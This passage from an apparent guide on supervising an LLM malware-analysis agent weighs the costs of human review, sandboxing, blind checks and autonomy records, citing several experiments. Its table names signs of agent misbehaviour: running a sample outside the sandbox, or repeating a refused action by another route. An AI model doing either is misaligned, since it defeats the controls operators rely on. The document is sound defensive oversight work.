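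The share of harmful requests that reviewers catch is the most doubtful input. At the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, review on the working machine would prevent an average loss of $27 and would still be worth its $15 cost. At the late-session rate of about 5%, it would prevent an average loss of $10 and cost more than it saved. Anthropic's testers were approving coding commands quickly, so their results may be a poor guide to a malware analyst who spends fifteen minutes on each request. But a developer who enters 70% into the formula should have some evidence for that figure.

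Moving the action to the disposable machine is better here than even a good review. On the working machine, the reviewer misses 30% of harmful actions, which leaves an average loss of $60 on top of the $15 for the review. On the disposable machine, with no review, the average loss from the same action is 50 cents. The chance of harm may differ between the two machines, but it would have to be vastly higher on the disposable one to make review the better choice.

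By the same formula, a few approvals can be worth more than many. Suppose the 1% is the risk for a whole run of 26 calls, and three of those calls account for all of it. Carefully reviewing all 26 would cost $390 and prevent an average loss of $140. Reviewing only those three would cost $45 and prevent the same loss.

### Why a wrong verdict needs its own calculation

The $50 in the table is the cost of rebuilding a machine. It doesn't include the cost of the damage if the agent reports that a dangerous sample is harmless and somebody installs it on 200 computers. A developer who used $50 as the cost of an error for the whole analysis would conclude, wrongly, that nobody needs to read the result.

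The chance of error is different too. In Microsoft's harder trial of Project Ire, the published rates imply that about 48% of the files Ire did not flag were malicious, and that about 11% of its flags were wrong. Suppose that a missed malicious file costs $20,000, that wrongly blocking a harmless one costs $500, and that an expert review costs $200 and catches 70% of errors:

```
"not flagged":  0.48 x 0.70 x $20,000 = $6,720 prevented, for $200
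"malicious":    0.11 x 0.70 x $500    = $38.50 prevented, for $200
```

On these assumptions, an expert should review every file that the agent did not flag and accept the agent's flags without review. This result depends on the invented costs. If the blocked file ran a hospital's medication system, a false alarm could cost far more than $500, and the flags would need review as well. The error rates come from one prototype tested on unusually hard files in 2025, so each laboratory needs to measure its own.

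A second LLM can do some of this reviewing, but it adds to the cost. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes a ransomware detector that sent 31.1% of 12,439 cases to an LLM reviewer. The average cost per case rose from 6.65 to 14.07 of the study's units, or about 24 extra units for each case the LLM reviewed. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.0041. That gain probably doesn't justify the cost for a low-value target. However, F1 doesn't account for the harm caused by a missed infection, so it can't settle on its own whether the reviewer was worth using. The result also comes from a single run.

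How many errors a reviewer catches depends on what the reviewer sees. A person who reads only the agent's summary will mostly judge whether it is well written. The REMnux server saves the full output of its tools whenever it gives the agent a shortened version, and the reviewer should have those files. For an important "harmless" verdict, the reviewer should also look for at least one thing the agent did not try, such as a run with a different date or computer name.

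### Records that justify more or less freedom

The same formula shows how good an agent's record must be before a developer drops a review. Review stops paying once the chance of harm falls below the cost of the review divided by the share caught and the loss:

```
working machine:     $15 / (0.70 x $20,000) = about 0.1%
disposable machine:  $15 / (0.70 x $50)     = about 43%
```

A laboratory would need about 2,800 actions in a row without a harmful proposal to be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 0.1%, but only six to be equally confident that it is below 43%. A short trial can therefore justify letting an agent run samples freely in a disposable machine, but hardly any laboratory will collect enough evidence to allow the same on an analyst's laptop. These figures assume that the actions are independent and that future samples resemble past ones, though hostile samples may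 not.

The count of harmful proposals must include those that a reviewer or the controller stopped. A high approval rate cannot replace this count, because tired reviewers approve nearly everything.

| Record | Grounds for more freedom | Grounds for less |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions at one stage | Enough harmless proposals in a row for the possible loss | One proposal to run a sample outside the sandbox, or to repeat a refused action by another route |
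| Planted dangerous commands | The controller blocks them without help from a person | Any of them runs |
| Isolation tests before each run | No outside address answers | One answers, whatever the agent did |
| Verdicts on samples with known behaviour | Few errors of the costly kind, including on samples with misleading text | A dangerous sample passes as harmless |
| Reviewers' changes to verdicts | Changes affect wording only | Reviewers often reverse the conclusion or find that the evidence is missing |

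An agent's record at one stage should count only for that stage. Reading 1,000 programs without trouble doesn't show how an agent will behave with a network connection. An agent should also return to closer supervision when it is given a new model, a new tool or a new kind of sample, at least until it has repeated the tests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that the performance of security agents can drift without continued updates and supervision, so even an unchanged system needs retesting from time to time.

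Operators should be quicker to remove an agent's autonomy than to grant it. Even after 2,000 clean runs, one sample reaching the internet is enough reason to stop all runs on that machine until somebody understands why it happened.

Blind checks give the best record of how accurate the agent's verdicts are. Each month, an analyst could analyse a random selection of the samples that the agent called harmless, without seeing its report. If 60 checks find no dangerous sample, the true error rate is probably below 5%. Whether that is low enough depends on the loss from one mistake. The checks take working time, but they also give analysts regular practice on ordinary samples, which they would otherwise lose once the agent handled all the easy ones.
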